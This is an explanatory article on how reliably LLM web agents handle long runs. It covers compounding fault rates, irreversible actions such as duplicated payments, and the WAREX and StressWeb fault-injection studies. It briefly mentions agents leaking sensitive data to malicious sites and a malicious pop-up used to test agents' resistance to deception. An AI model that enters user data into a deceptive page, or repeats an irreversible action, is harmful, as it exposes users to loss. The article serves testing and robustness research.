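# Robustness of web agents over many steps: transient errors, malicious pages and sensitive data

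## How a web agent works, and why errors add up over a run

A web agent is a system in which a language model operates a web browser to carry out a task for a person, such as buying a product or booking a hotel room. The person writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between pages until it finishes or stops. A step is one cycle of reading a page, choosing an action and having the browser perform it. A run is all the steps of one attempt at a task. A run may take dozens of steps on pages that the agent's developers do not control, so its outcome depends on the agent's robustness, which is how well it copes when a page loads badly, a button does nothing or a site is designed to deceive it.

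*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025), which presents a tool for injecting faults into tests of web agents, says that these agents can behave safely and reliably at one point in a run and still go wrong a step later. An agent may, for instance, type a user's sensitive information into a malicious website, or crash completely because of a simple transient error, meaning a fault that goes away by itself or on a retry. The statement comes from the paper's review of earlier work, which contrasts agents with language models that face a single hostile input, and it serves more as motivation for the experiments than as a result of them. The leak is harder to undo than the crash, because whoever built a forged form keeps any password entered there, while the user can usually restart a crashed task.

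### One purchase, step by step

*WebShop* (2022) is a simulated online shop for testing agents. It has 1.18 million real products and over 12,000 written instructions, according to *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025). In an example from *AgentBoard* (2024), the instruction is to buy a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin for under 50 dollars. The agent does this in five actions: it searches for the description, clicks a product in the results, selects the scent, selects the 3-ounce size and clicks Buy Now, which ends the task.

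After every action except the last, the shop returns a new page, and the agent chooses again. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes each step t as a choice of action based on the user's task, the current observation and the history of earlier steps. The action then produces the next observation. The order of actions matters even in a shop this small. Search works only from the start page, and according to the agent instructions in *vSFT* (2026), a search from anywhere else is invalid and wastes a step. An agent that clicks Buy Now before choosing the size loses part of its score and has no later step in which to choose it.

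On a real site, the model may receive the page as a screenshot, as the page's code (usually shortened), or as the accessibility tree, a structured list of headings, buttons and fields that browsers produce for screen readers. Of the three agents that Kara and colleagues tested, one works from the accessibility tree alone, another from the tree plus a screenshot, and the third from a screenshot plus simplified page code. An agent that sees only the tree may not notice that a page is half drawn, which would be obvious in a screenshot.

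The backend model is the language model that makes the decisions. It takes in text and images and returns text, so it needs other software, called the harness, to operate the browser. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to hands on the keyboard and mouse. The harness sends the task, and the model replies with one or more actions. The harness performs them in order and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. The actions OpenAI lists include click, scroll, type, drag and wait.

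*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness's work into interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action. It examined 68 open-source projects. In 85.0% of them, a language model first rewrites the user's instruction into a structured goal, and in 83.8%, fixed rules turn the chosen action into a browser operation. An error in any of these parts can make a sound decision fail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* gives an easily overlooked example. For the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic's interface shrinks any screenshot above 1,568 pixels on its long edge or 1.15 megapixels in total. The model then picks a click position on the smaller image, but the harness applies it to the original, so the click can miss.

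The harness also keeps the history. In the sample code of Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, it adds each response to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model at the next call. The list records what the agent has already done, such as choosing the scent, but it also keeps early mistakes in the model's input. The same sample code stops after 10 cycles unless the developer changes the number. Nearly every test of web agents has a similar limit, such as 10 turns in the shop and 20, 25 and 30 steps for the three agents in *WAREX*. The limit prevents endless loops and runaway cost, but it also leaves fewer steps for recovering from errors. The deodorant task takes five of the ten allowed actions, so the agent can waste at most five.

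### How small fault rates compound

Suppose that an agent completes a task with probability s when nothing goes wrong. Each of the n steps meets a fault with probability q, and the agent recovers from a fault with probability r. A given step then ruins the run with probability q(1 − r), and the run succeeds with probability

s × (1 − q(1 − r))^n

Suppose an agent completes 95% of 20-step tasks when there are no faults, and each step has a 2% chance of a fault (s = 0.95, n = 20, q = 0.02). If it never recovers from a fault, its success rate drops to about 63%. If it recovers from 90% of faults (r = 0.9), the rate is about 91%. These inputs are illustrative, and r = 0.9 may be generous. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters a tool call that had failed with a transient error, where the right response was to repeat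 the call. Five of the models did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The models were calling software tools, not driving a browser, and a retry is not the only way to recover, so 0.37 is a rough stand-in for r at best.

| Steps in the run | r = 0 | r = 0.37 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 89% | 94% |
| 20 | 63% | 74% | 91% |
| 50 | 35% | 50% | 86% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version of this model, in which every step succeeds with the same independent probability p and no error is corrected. The probability of success after t steps is then p^t, and the longest task that an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At p = 0.98, the agent's chance of success falls to 50% after about 34 steps. Recovering from nine faults in ten, as in the example, raises p to 0.998 and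 the number of steps to about 346. The same curve also supports the paper's encouraging conclusion that a small gain in reliability per step greatly increases the length of task an agent can complete.

If one transient error derails an otherwise reliable agent, r is close to zero. But a low success rate on long tasks can also come from frequent faults, the length of the run, or an agent that was never good at the task, so it does not by itself show that r is low.

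Harm that nobody can undo follows a different formula. If each step carries a probability h of such an act, the chance of at least one in a run is

1 − (1 − h)^n

which comes to about 26% for h = 1% and n = 30. Recovery does not appear in it, since nothing the agent does afterwards takes the act back.

### Where the formulas mislead

The 26% figure is the easier one to misuse, because it is calculated as if every step were equally dangerous. In the deodorant run, only clicking Buy Now can spend money. If two steps out of thirty involve a payment or a private detail, a 1% risk at each gives about 2% for the run. If the risk at each of those two steps is 10%, because someone built the page to deceive, the run's risk is 19%. The risk depends on how many steps expose the user and how the agent behaves at those steps, and an average over all steps hides both. A dangerous step can also look normal.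 *Before Acting, Change the State* points out that an action can fit the user's task and still have a consequence the user never authorised, because of an option or setting already in force on the page. For example, if a subscription box beside the Buy Now button is already ticked, clicking the button would also start a subscription.

Steps are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to keep a running total as words appeared one per turn. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, models made more errors as the number of planted errors increased. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents than for those of 2024. *The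 Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a related failure in which an early wrong assumption stays in the agent's working material and later steps build on it as if it were correct.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured the decline directly on synthetic tasks. Accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. The models were mostly small or old. The paper's projections to realistic run lengths deserve little weight, because the formula Mittal uses gives about 2% for eight steps at a reliability of 0.61 per step, but the paper reports 42%.

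Faults also cluster, which can raise or lower the success rate. Suppose that all the faults fall in one run out of ten and affect a fifth of its steps. The average is still 2% per step, but without recovery the agent now succeeds about 86% of the time instead of 63%. The simple formula overstates the loss here because it spreads the faults over all the runs, so more of them fail. But clustering can also make recovery less likely. If a site is down for ten minutes, an agent that retries at once will fail again, so r falls just when faults come together. The mismatched screenshot is an extreme case, since it can recur at every click and no retry fixes it. Some clustering comes from the agent itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which failures cluster at a particular stage of a run.

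It is an open question whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on, even where the data are much better than for browsing. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed results from METR, a research organisation that ranks mostly software tasks by how long a human needs to do them. A model with a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, but has since withdrawn the constant-risk hypothesis, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve that suggested a declining risk.

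Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such a curve cannot show whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and the long tasks that an agent still completes tend to be the easier ones, so the risk can appear to fall across the whole set while it is constant or rising within every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In METR's earlier data release, such runs by five leading models are evidence against a declining risk, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

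### What a later step can repair

An agent can recover from a failed page load, a poor search or a click on the wrong product by taking some extra steps, but it can't undo a click on Buy Now. *WebGuard* (2025) grades web actions in a similar way. It rates adding an item to a cart as low severity because the user can reverse it, and deleting an account or sending an email as high severity. After repeated failures, the testing tool in *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) goes back to the last page where things were in order. If it reaches a submitted form, a deletion, a sent message or a payment on the way, it stops there and makes a new plan. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends extra checks or a human's confirmation before any such action.

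Agents that can return to an earlier step often do so in successful runs. *WebOperator* (2025), an agent that can explore several courses of action, backtracked at least once in about 40% of the tasks it completed on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. It had more difficulty predicting which actions could not be undone. Only about 37% of the actions it flagged as possibly destructive changed stored data.

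The time available to repair an error varies. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, identifies the decisive error and the later point after which no recovery occurs, and calls the interval between them the fix window. In one of its examples, the error comes at step 4 and the window closes at step 7. Many actions on accounts and payments have no fix window. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that tool-calling agents had made during their own work. They demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable. Where they could pinpoint when correction became impossible, it was at the erroneous action itself. Although the set included fixable errors, the best model fully recovered in only 16% of its unaided attempts.

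How much harm a transient error does depends on when it happens. If the connection drops while the search results load, the agent reloads the page and loses a step. If it drops just after the agent clicks Buy Now, the shop may have taken the order even though no confirmation arrived. Woo and colleagues note that a timeout alone does not show that the action failed. *UndoBench* (2026) tested tool-calling agents by withholding the confirmation after an action had gone through, and simply retrying duplicated the action in 512 of 960 trials. One remedy, which *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) describes among related work, is to treat a lost response as a third outcome besides success and failure, and to check what happened before retrying. A shopping agent would check the list of orders before trying to buy again.

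An agent that retries often will therefore score well on r in the first formula but may raise h in the second. A run can cause damage and still count as a success. In one of the environments that Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of them the user had still paid twice.

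## Network and server errors: the WAREX experiments

The recovery probability r determines how much a transient error reduces a web agent's chance of completing its task. Testers can estimate r by fault injection, which means causing errors on purpose and counting how many runs recover. Kara and colleagues built WAREX to do this on existing web-task benchmarks. These benchmarks usually run over a stable network, so an agent can score well without ever encountering a page that fails to load.

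### A proxy between the browser and the site

WAREX is a proxy, a program on the network that passes data between the agent's browser and the website. Browsers and sites encrypt the data they exchange, so a proxy that only passed it along could not read or change it. WAREX therefore keeps separate encrypted connections with the browser and the site. The browser accepts this because the testers have installed the proxy's certificate as trusted.

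When the agent opens a page, the browser sends its request to the proxy, which decrypts it, re-encrypts it and forwards it to the site. When the site returns the page, the proxy applies an injection script, a set of rules the tester wrote. If no rule matches, the browser gets the page unchanged. If one matches, the proxy holds back the response or replaces it with an error page, and the agent has to choose its next action based on whatever arrives. The site and the agent's code run unmodified.

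Each rule specifies a type of fault and how often it occurs. The tester can apply the rule to one web address or to every address that fits a pattern, and can make the fault occur the first time the agent loads the page, every third time, or a set number of times at random points in the run. A rule that blocks only the first load imitates a transient error, which the agent can get past by reloading. If the rule blocks every load, reloading doesn't help, as when a site is down.

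Some earlier testing tools changed only the agent's view of the page. One of them drew a pop-up into the screenshots and accessibility trees that the agent received, recorded whether the agent clicked it, and then ended the test. A proxy changes the page itself, which loads in a real browser with its cookies and stored data intact, so the run continues and the tester can see what the agent does next. Kara and colleagues also used the proxy to insert a malicious pop-up, which tests an agent's resistance to deception more than its ability to recover from faults.

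A proxy like WAREX cannot read traffic from certain programs, because they refuse any certificate other than the site's own. WAREX also made runs about 10% slower on average. Kara and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without it and found that it did not lower the agents' success rates when it injected nothing.

The proxy can also intercept the harness's calls to the backend model. It uses them to measure the steps, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and time in every run, even when the agent's code is closed.

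The idea goes back to *WABER*, which used the same kind of proxy to add measures of reliability and efficiency to existing tests. Reliability meant how consistently an agent completes tasks despite transient faults, and efficiency meant speed and cost. Two agents, Stacked LLM Policy (SteP) and Agent Workflow Memory, were tested this way on WebArena, and both struggled to complete tasks. WAREX kept SteP and extended the tests to more sites, more agents and deliberate attacks.

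### What happened to the success rates

Kara and colleagues injected three kinds of fault. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page instead of the real one, as a browser does when the connection drops. For a server error, it returned the code 500, which sites use to report an internal failure. For a script failure, it delivered the page but held back the JavaScript, the code that makes buttons and menus work, for ten seconds. In all three cases a person would probably reload the page, and Kara and colleagues expected an agent to do the same.

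The WAREX experiments used 660 tasks from WebArena, leaving out its map site because of set-up problems. They also used all 112 tasks from REAL, which copies popular sites such as Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn, and all 643 from WebVoyager, which uses 15 live sites. Each test set had its own agent, and all three agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps per run, with the proxy in place throughout.

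| Test set | No fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4%, 12.6 steps | 3.7%, 3.2 steps | 5.3%, 3.0 steps |
| REAL | 17.0%, 18.6 steps | 4.5%, 6.3 steps | 7.1%, 12.8 steps |
| WebVoyager | 42%, 17.1 steps | 2%, 24.4 steps | 30%, 19.4 steps |

On WebArena, the agent completed about 82 tasks when there were no faults and about 24 with network errors, a difference far too large to be due to chance. REAL has so few tasks that a single one noticeably changes the percentages. Its three percentages represent 19, 5 and 8 completed tasks, so the drop is fairly reliable, but the difference between network and server errors could easily be due to chance.

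### Giving up early, or carrying on to no purpose

In the WebArena runs, the agent responded to a network error by immediately reporting that the task was infeasible. The runs averaged 3.2 steps, so at most about a quarter of them can have lasted as long as ten. The error must therefore usually have occurred near the start, before the agent had done any work that it could lose. Recovery would have taken little effort, because a reload would have used only one of the agent's 20 permitted steps.

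Giving up at least saves time and tokens. The average WebArena run took 61 seconds under network errors instead of 160, and the model read 7,300 tokens instead of 40,100. Kara and colleagues suggest that developers could treat a sudden fall in steps and cost as a sign that an agent has hit an infrastructure fault.

That sign would have failed on WebVoyager, where network errors raised the average run from 17.1 steps to 24.4, out of a maximum of 30, and input tokens rose by about half. The success rate was 2%. Kara and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model detects that it cannot reach Google over a broken connection and so reports the task as infeasible. The step count makes this unlikely for most runs, at least if the report came early, because the average could not have reached 24.4 if more than about one run in five had ended by the third step. Most of the agents seem to have kept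 acting for a long time without getting back to the task.

WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when it meets an error or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out. After a server error on one site, Google still loads, and the agent can search for the site or for another source of the same information. This probably explains why the success rate fell only from 42% to 30%. Most of the recovery was due to the harness's developers, who had chosen this fallback in advance. It depends on the rest of the web being reachable, so it helps when one site fails but not when the agent loses its connection.

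### Scripts that load late

The results for late scripts were mixed. On WebVoyager, the proxy delayed five responses per task, and the success rate rose slightly, by 2%. Live commercial pages load many scripts, so five late ones seldom matter. The simulated sites load far fewer, so each delay removed a larger part of the page. On REAL, some of the delayed files controlled the page's layout.

The browser driver, the software a harness uses to operate the browser, also made a difference. The agents for WebArena and REAL use Playwright, and they got noticeably worse once a delay exceeded five seconds. The WebVoyager agent uses Selenium and declined only when delays exceeded thirty seconds. Some of the difference between the test sets may therefore reflect how the two drivers handle slow pages rather than the agents' judgement.

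Kara and colleagues also ran REAL with two open models as backends. Qwen2.5-VL has 72 billion parameters and reads images, while GPT-OSS has 20 billion and reads only text. Over the 112 tasks, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, Qwen2.5-VL 37 times and GPT-OSS 15 times. In the logs, Qwen2.5-VL recognised that its clicks kept failing and reloaded the page for that reason. Kara and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS's lower number of reloads to both its lack of screenshots and its much smaller size.

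### One instruction to reload

The simplest remedy Kara and colleagues tried was to add a few sentences to the agent's instructions. The sentences explained that browsing may involve slow pages, timeouts and server errors, and that in such cases the agent should "use the Refresh command to reload the page rather than using Google".

| Test set | No fault | Network error, with instruction | Server error, with instruction |
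|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4%, 12.6 steps | 7.1%, 6.4 steps | 9.0%, 7.8 steps |
| REAL | 17.0%, 18.6 steps | 3.6%, 19.0 steps | 8.9%, 19.7 steps |
| WebVoyager | 42%, 17.1 steps | 41%, 18.0 steps | 41%, 18.1 steps |

On WebVoyager, the instruction raised the success rate under network errors from 2% to 41%, almost the level without faults. The model and the tasks were the same, so GPT-4o was already able to reload a page and carry on, but did not do so unless told to. Because a few sentences of instruction nearly eliminated this failure, it is a much smaller problem than one that needs a better model.

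The size of the gain under server errors is less certain, because the preprint's text and appendix table disagree. The text puts the improvement on WebVoyager at 0.25%, but the table shows a rise from 30% to 41%. The table is more likely to be right. Elsewhere the text describes the original loss as a 1.4-fold drop, which matches a fall from 42% to 30%, and the table lists the repaired rate as 2% below the rate without faults, which matches 41%. However, the table gives the same running time, 73.26 seconds, for WebArena's server errors with and without the instruction, although the number of steps more than doubled. Someone may have copied a figure into the wrong row, so the 41% is probable but not certain.

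On WebArena, the agent recovered only part of its lost performance. Its runs remained much shorter than normal, which suggests that it still gave up early in many of them despite the instruction.

On REAL, the instruction stopped the agent from giving up but did not help it succeed. Runs under network errors lengthened from 6.3 steps to 19.0, about as long as runs without faults, and the model read nearly three times as many tokens. The agent completed four tasks with the instruction and five without it, which is no real difference. If the instruction had worked as it did on WebVoyager, it should have recovered about a dozen tasks.

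An agent has to recognise a transient error before it can follow a rule about transient errors, and the other two models did this unevenly. With the same instruction on REAL, GPT-OSS reloaded 42 times in the network tests and 107 times in the server tests. Qwen2.5-VL reloaded only twice in the network tests but 90 times in the server tests, or about four times for every five tasks. A plain error code may be easier to identify than a page that reports a lost connection.

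### How many faults each run met

To turn these results into a value for r, one needs to know how many faults the agent had to survive. The preprint describes rules for injecting a fault once, several times or at every load, but it does not state which of them Kara and colleagues used for the network and server tests. If each run meets k faults and the agent must recover from all of them, its success rate is

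s × r^k

where s is again its success rate without faults. Dividing the rate with faults by s and taking the k-th root gives r. The same drop in success can therefore mean a very fragile agent or a fairly robust one.

| Test | r if one fault per run | r if two | r if five |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, network | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| WebArena, server | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| REAL, network | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
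| REAL, server | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| WebVoyager, network | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| WebVoyager, server | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The step counts give some indirect evidence of how many faults occurred in each run. On WebVoyager, runs with the reload instruction took about one step more than runs without faults, and a single reload takes one step. This fits one fault per run, or a brief outage that a single reload clears, but not five separate faults. On WebArena, the agent usually stopped after about three steps, so it had little opportunity to meet a second fault. For these two test sets, the column for one fault is probably about right.

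The cause of the REAL results remains unclear. The pattern in the table would appear if the fault came back at every reload and the agent kept trying until its steps ran out. It would also appear if the agent misread the error page and strayed from the task. In the first case, the test would be measuring how an agent copes with a site that is down, and r would be the wrong name for the result.

On the most likely reading, GPT-4o without special instructions recovered from a single fault about 30% to 43% of the time on WebArena. On WebVoyager, it recovered about 5% of the time from a lost connection and 71% of the time from a server error. These rates fall both above and below the 37% upper limit that Woo and colleagues found for most of their tool-calling models. On WebVoyager, a single transient failure usually derailed the agent if it was a lost connection, but not if it was a server error.

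The words "otherwise reliable" fit these agents less well, because even without faults they failed 88% of the tasks on WebArena, 83% on REAL and 58% on WebVoyager. The tasks they completed were presumably among the easier ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when an agent works correctly through most of a long, difficult task and then loses its connection near the end.

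Part of the low baseline comes from the set-up. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train web agents on live sites, lists earlier results in which GPT-4o completed 65.1% of WebVoyager tasks. That test used a different harness, allowed 100 steps instead of 30, and used a revised set of 595 tasks that excluded infeasible and outdated ones. GPT-5 reached 90.6% under the same conditions. An agent with a 90% success rate would be much closer to "otherwise reliable", and we can't infer from the GPT-4o results how often such an agent would try reloading the page.

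The drops also apply only to runs in which a fault occurred. If only one run in twenty had a network error and r were 0.3, the WebArena agent's overall success rate would fall from 12.4% to about 12.0%. Whether a low r matters in practice depends on how often real connections and servers fail during a run, which WAREX does not measure.

### Training a model to recover

An instruction works only if the model applies it at the right moment. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Kara and colleagues instead tried fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. They used WAREX to generate runs in which an agent recovers from a fault, then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on those runs. Its error recovery rate improved by 88.9% in relative terms.

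A relative improvement of 88.9% could mean that the recovery rate rose from 9% to 17%, or from 45% to 85%. At 17%, the agent would still fail to recover from about five faults out of six. The percentage therefore supports the claim that models can learn recovery from examples, but it does not show that the trained model recovers reliably.

Extra training may also help for reasons unrelated to recovery, since practising web tasks of any kind should make a model better at them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) separates these effects for computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop rather than only a browser. It compares two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. One was trained on 8,577 recovery runs, each of which began with a history containing an error and then showed how to fix it. The other was trained on successful runs of the same workflows that started from a clean state. The training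 was otherwise identical.

When the models had to continue from earlier failures by Qwen models, the untrained model met 5.0% of the task requirements. This rose to 10.7% after training on successful runs and 16.1% after training on recovery runs, so about half of the improvement came from the examples of recovery rather than ordinary practice. These examples also helped with normal tasks. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long web tasks, the model solved 24.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts before training, 28.4% after training on successful runs and 34.9% after training on recovery runs.

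Given three attempts, the model trained on recovery runs fully repaired only 1.9% of the failures, compared with 0.2% for the untrained model. This is more than a ninefold improvement, but the trained model still nearly always failed. The failures were errors in the agent's own work across several applications, which are much harder to fix than a page that needs reloading.

### What goes wrong on live sites

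Injected faults show how an agent reacts, but not which faults it will meet. A failure analysis by Yang and colleagues gives some idea of the latter. In June 2026 they published an agent built on a 4-billion-parameter model, which they had trained by letting it attempt tasks on live websites. It completed an average of 68.4% of tasks across three live test sets. Of the 100 failed runs they examined, 51 failed because of problems with access and the environment, 27 because of weaknesses in reasoning or in keeping track of the user's requirements, and 13 because of errors in reading or operating the page. The other 9 came from badly defined tasks or mistakes by the model that judged success.

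If those 100 runs are typical of the agent's failures, it lost roughly one task in six to problems with access and the environment. This supports the view that agents are limited by conditions on the live web as well as by the quality of their decisions. It is weaker evidence about transient errors, because the problems Yang and colleagues describe on live sites include pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and outright blocking as well as brief network failures. Reloading the page does not help an agent that the site is deliberately blocking.

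Their harness also handles many transient errors before the model sees them. It tries the first page of each task several times, which covers dropped connections, slow scripts and bot checks that pass on a second attempt, and it can retry a failed browser operation later in the run. Most of the 51 failures are therefore probably problems that retrying does not solve.

Building a retry into the harness has a clear advantage over telling the model to reload the page, because the model doesn't have to recognise the fault. Automatic retries suit page loads but not orders, which they could duplicate.

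For the faults that do reach the model, Yang and colleagues have the browser report the outcome of every action in a short text. If a page fails to open, the agent receives a message that names the protocol error, and the message stays in its history after the screenshot is gone. To measure the effect, they trained a version of the agent without these reports. Its success rate was 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager, 8.0 lower on Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on 136 live sites) and 6.6 lower on DeepShop (shopping tasks). The reports also cover clicks, typing and scrolling, so only part of this benefit can come from better handling of network errors. The result still suggests that some failures to recover occur because the agent lacks information about what went wrong.

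Training raised the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning mentioned a blocker, such as a CAPTCHA or a refusal of access, from 14.2% to 23.7%. Yang and colleagues counted these mentions by searching for set phrases, so the increase shows that the agent identified more obstacles in its reasoning, but not that it overcame more of them.

Their training procedure also removed many outages from the agent's experience. They could exclude runs that ended in an infrastructure failure and put repeatedly unreachable sites on a list to avoid. This makes sense for teaching a model to complete tasks, since a run that fails because a server crashed gives misleading feedback about the agent's choices. But it also gives the agent less practice with failing sites. The fine-tuning in WAREX instead creates the faults that this procedure filters out.

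The same filtering affects test scores. For their official results, Yang and colleagues followed earlier work and used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. They also report a success rate that excludes tasks that ended because of a blocked page or lost browser session. Both are reasonable ways to compare models, but anyone who runs the agent in an ordinary browser should expect a higher failure rate than in the official results.

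### Taking another route

When reloading does not help, an agent can try to get the same result elsewhere. WebVoyager does this in a fixed way, by returning to Google. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a more flexible approach. A manager model divides the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. Up to four agents work on the subtasks that are ready, each on its own virtual machine. As each agent finishes, the manager reads its result and latest screenshots, and can then add, remove or rewrite parts of the plan.

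One example is a trip from London to Seoul. The manager started searches for hotel reviews and flights at the same time. When some searches were blocked, it sent agents to other hotel and flight sites, then made a recommendation from what they had found. A single agent could in principle have done the same, but it would have had to notice that a search was blocked, keep track of the rest of the task and have enough steps left.

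On the long tasks in Odysseys, the success rate rose from 8.5% for a single agent to 34.0% for the group. The agents ran on Qwen3.6-27B and the manager on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The group still reached 32.0% when Qwen3.6-27B was also the manager, so most of the improvement did not depend on a more capable manager. On the mostly shorter tasks of Online-Mind2Web, the success rate rose only from 52.2% to 55.6%.

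These results are for ordinary tasks without injected faults, and the group had advantages beyond being able to get around a blocked site. It split long tasks into manageable parts and could carry out more actions in total. A further experiment isolates the effect of changing the plan, though on 36 desktop tasks rather than on the web. With no plan at all, the system completed 9 tasks (25%). With an initial plan that the manager could not revise, it completed 10 (27.8%). It completed 17 (47.2%) with up to five changes to the plan, and 21 (58.3%) with up to ten. Having a plan at the start therefore helped very little, and most of the benefit came from revising it as results arrived.

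The extra attempts take time when the work cannot run in parallel. On Online-Mind2Web, the median task took 33.6 minutes with the group and 18.5 with a single agent. On Odysseys, where several searches could run at once, the group took 110 minutes and the single agent took 162.

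## Clicks and forms that fail without notice: the StressWeb experiments

A lost connection or a server error usually shows the agent an error page, but other faults give no such sign. A click may do nothing, or the page may confirm a change that the server never stored. To recover, the agent must compare the page with what it expected, then decide whether to repeat the action, try something else or do nothing.

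In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on faults of this kind by building websites whose behaviour they could change. They first wrote 149 tasks, then used an automated process to build ten sites that supported them, and checked and lightly corrected the sites by hand. The sites include a shop, a food delivery service, a calendar, an email program and a file store. Each of eight models attempted every task seven times with the same instruction, once on the clean site and once under each of six disturbances.

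A run could take up to 100 steps. At each step the agent received the page's code, the current screenshot and the two before it, and a history of its actions and their outcomes. To score a run, scripts compared the state of the page after every action with a list of checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The agent's own report of success did not count. The checkpoint pass rate gives credit for partial progress, so the share of tasks the agents finished was probably lower than the rates below.

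### Six ways to disturb a page

Two of the disturbances affect how the agent perceives the page. One resizes text and rotates and shifts elements. The other leaves the layout alone but clutters the page's code with split-up text, hidden elements and decoys, much as some real sites do to hinder scraping.

Two other conditions interrupt the agent's actions. In the random-failure condition, each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing. In the pop-up condition, windows with varying messages and buttons appear during the task.

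The last two change the rule for clicking, so that some controls that normally respond to a single click need a double click. In one, the page displays a notice about this. In the other, a single click only selects the item, as it does with a file on a computer desktop, and the agent has to work out that it needs to double-click.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Agents' steps | Human steps |
|---|---|---|---|
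| Clean | 53.9% | 62.0 | 7.0 |
| Cluttered code | 49.8% | 63.5 | 7.0 |
| Random failures | 46.1% | 66.5 | 10.3 |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | 63.7 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Double click, with notice | 31.3% | 87.0 | 7.8 |
| Double click, no notice | 26.2% | 90.7 | 7.7 |

The agents' figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. All eight scored lower under every disturbance than on the clean sites. Their clean scores ranged from 43.0% for Haiku to 61.4% for o4-mini, although Bai and colleagues give the lowest score as 46.7% in their text. They also write that GPT-5.2 took more than 60 extra steps under the unannounced double-click rule, but the step counts in the table give a difference of 29.

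The human testers, who were computer science graduate students, passed every checkpoint. On the clean sites they needed seven steps, while the agents took 62. The agents were therefore struggling even without faults, so StressWeb, like WAREX, shows little about agents that are reliable under normal conditions.

### When to click again

Suppose a task takes seven actions, as it did on average for the students, and each action fails with probability 0.35. The chance that all seven work the first time is 0.65^7, or about 5%. Someone who repeats each action until it works needs an average of 1/0.65 attempts per action, or 10.8 for the whole task. The students took 10.3 steps, about what we would expect if they simply repeated failed actions.

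If the agent can retry each failed action once, its chance of completing all seven actions rises from 5% to 40%. With up to two retries per action, it rises to 74%, and with up to three, to 90%.

The agents recovered from roughly nine in ten of these failures. They kept about 86% of their clean score, which, with seven actions and q = 0.35 in the formula for a run with faults, gives a recovery probability r of about 0.94. Early checkpoints have fewer actions before them, so four may be a fairer average than seven, and r is then about 0.89. Had the agents never recovered, they would have kept only 5% of their score with seven actions, or 18% with four. The estimate is rough because it applies a formula for whole tasks to a score with partial credit, but it makes it unlikely that a single lost click usually makes a run fail.

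The test made recovery fairly easy. The page stayed unchanged after a lost click, so the agent could see that something was missing, and 100 steps left plenty of room to retry. The agents' instructions were to try different coordinates or another selector (the description the harness uses to find an element on the page) after a failed action. If the failure is random, clicking the same button through another selector is a retry with a 65% chance of working.

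None of this helps when the rule has changed. The browser treats single clicks several seconds apart as separate clicks, so an agent that repeats them will never produce a double click. The students needed less than one extra step to adapt. The agents lost about half of their clean score without the notice and more than two fifths with it. The notice raised Opus 4.5's score by 10 points but GLM-4.6V's by only 0.3. Some of the loss may come from the set-up. The prompt that Bai and colleagues published shortens the list of available actions and has no double click in its examples, so readers can't tell how clearly the agents were told that they could double-click.

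A single unresponsive click doesn't show whether the failure is random or due to a changed rule or a blocked control, but repeated failures help to tell these apart. At a random failure rate of 35%, three attempts in a row fail about 4% of the time, and ten in a row fail about once in 36,000 cases. Retrying makes sense after the first failure, but after the third or fourth, a changed rule or a blocked control becomes a more plausible explanation than chance, unless such changes are very rare.

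Many agents went well past that point. Bai and colleagues counted consecutive actions that were identical in type and details.

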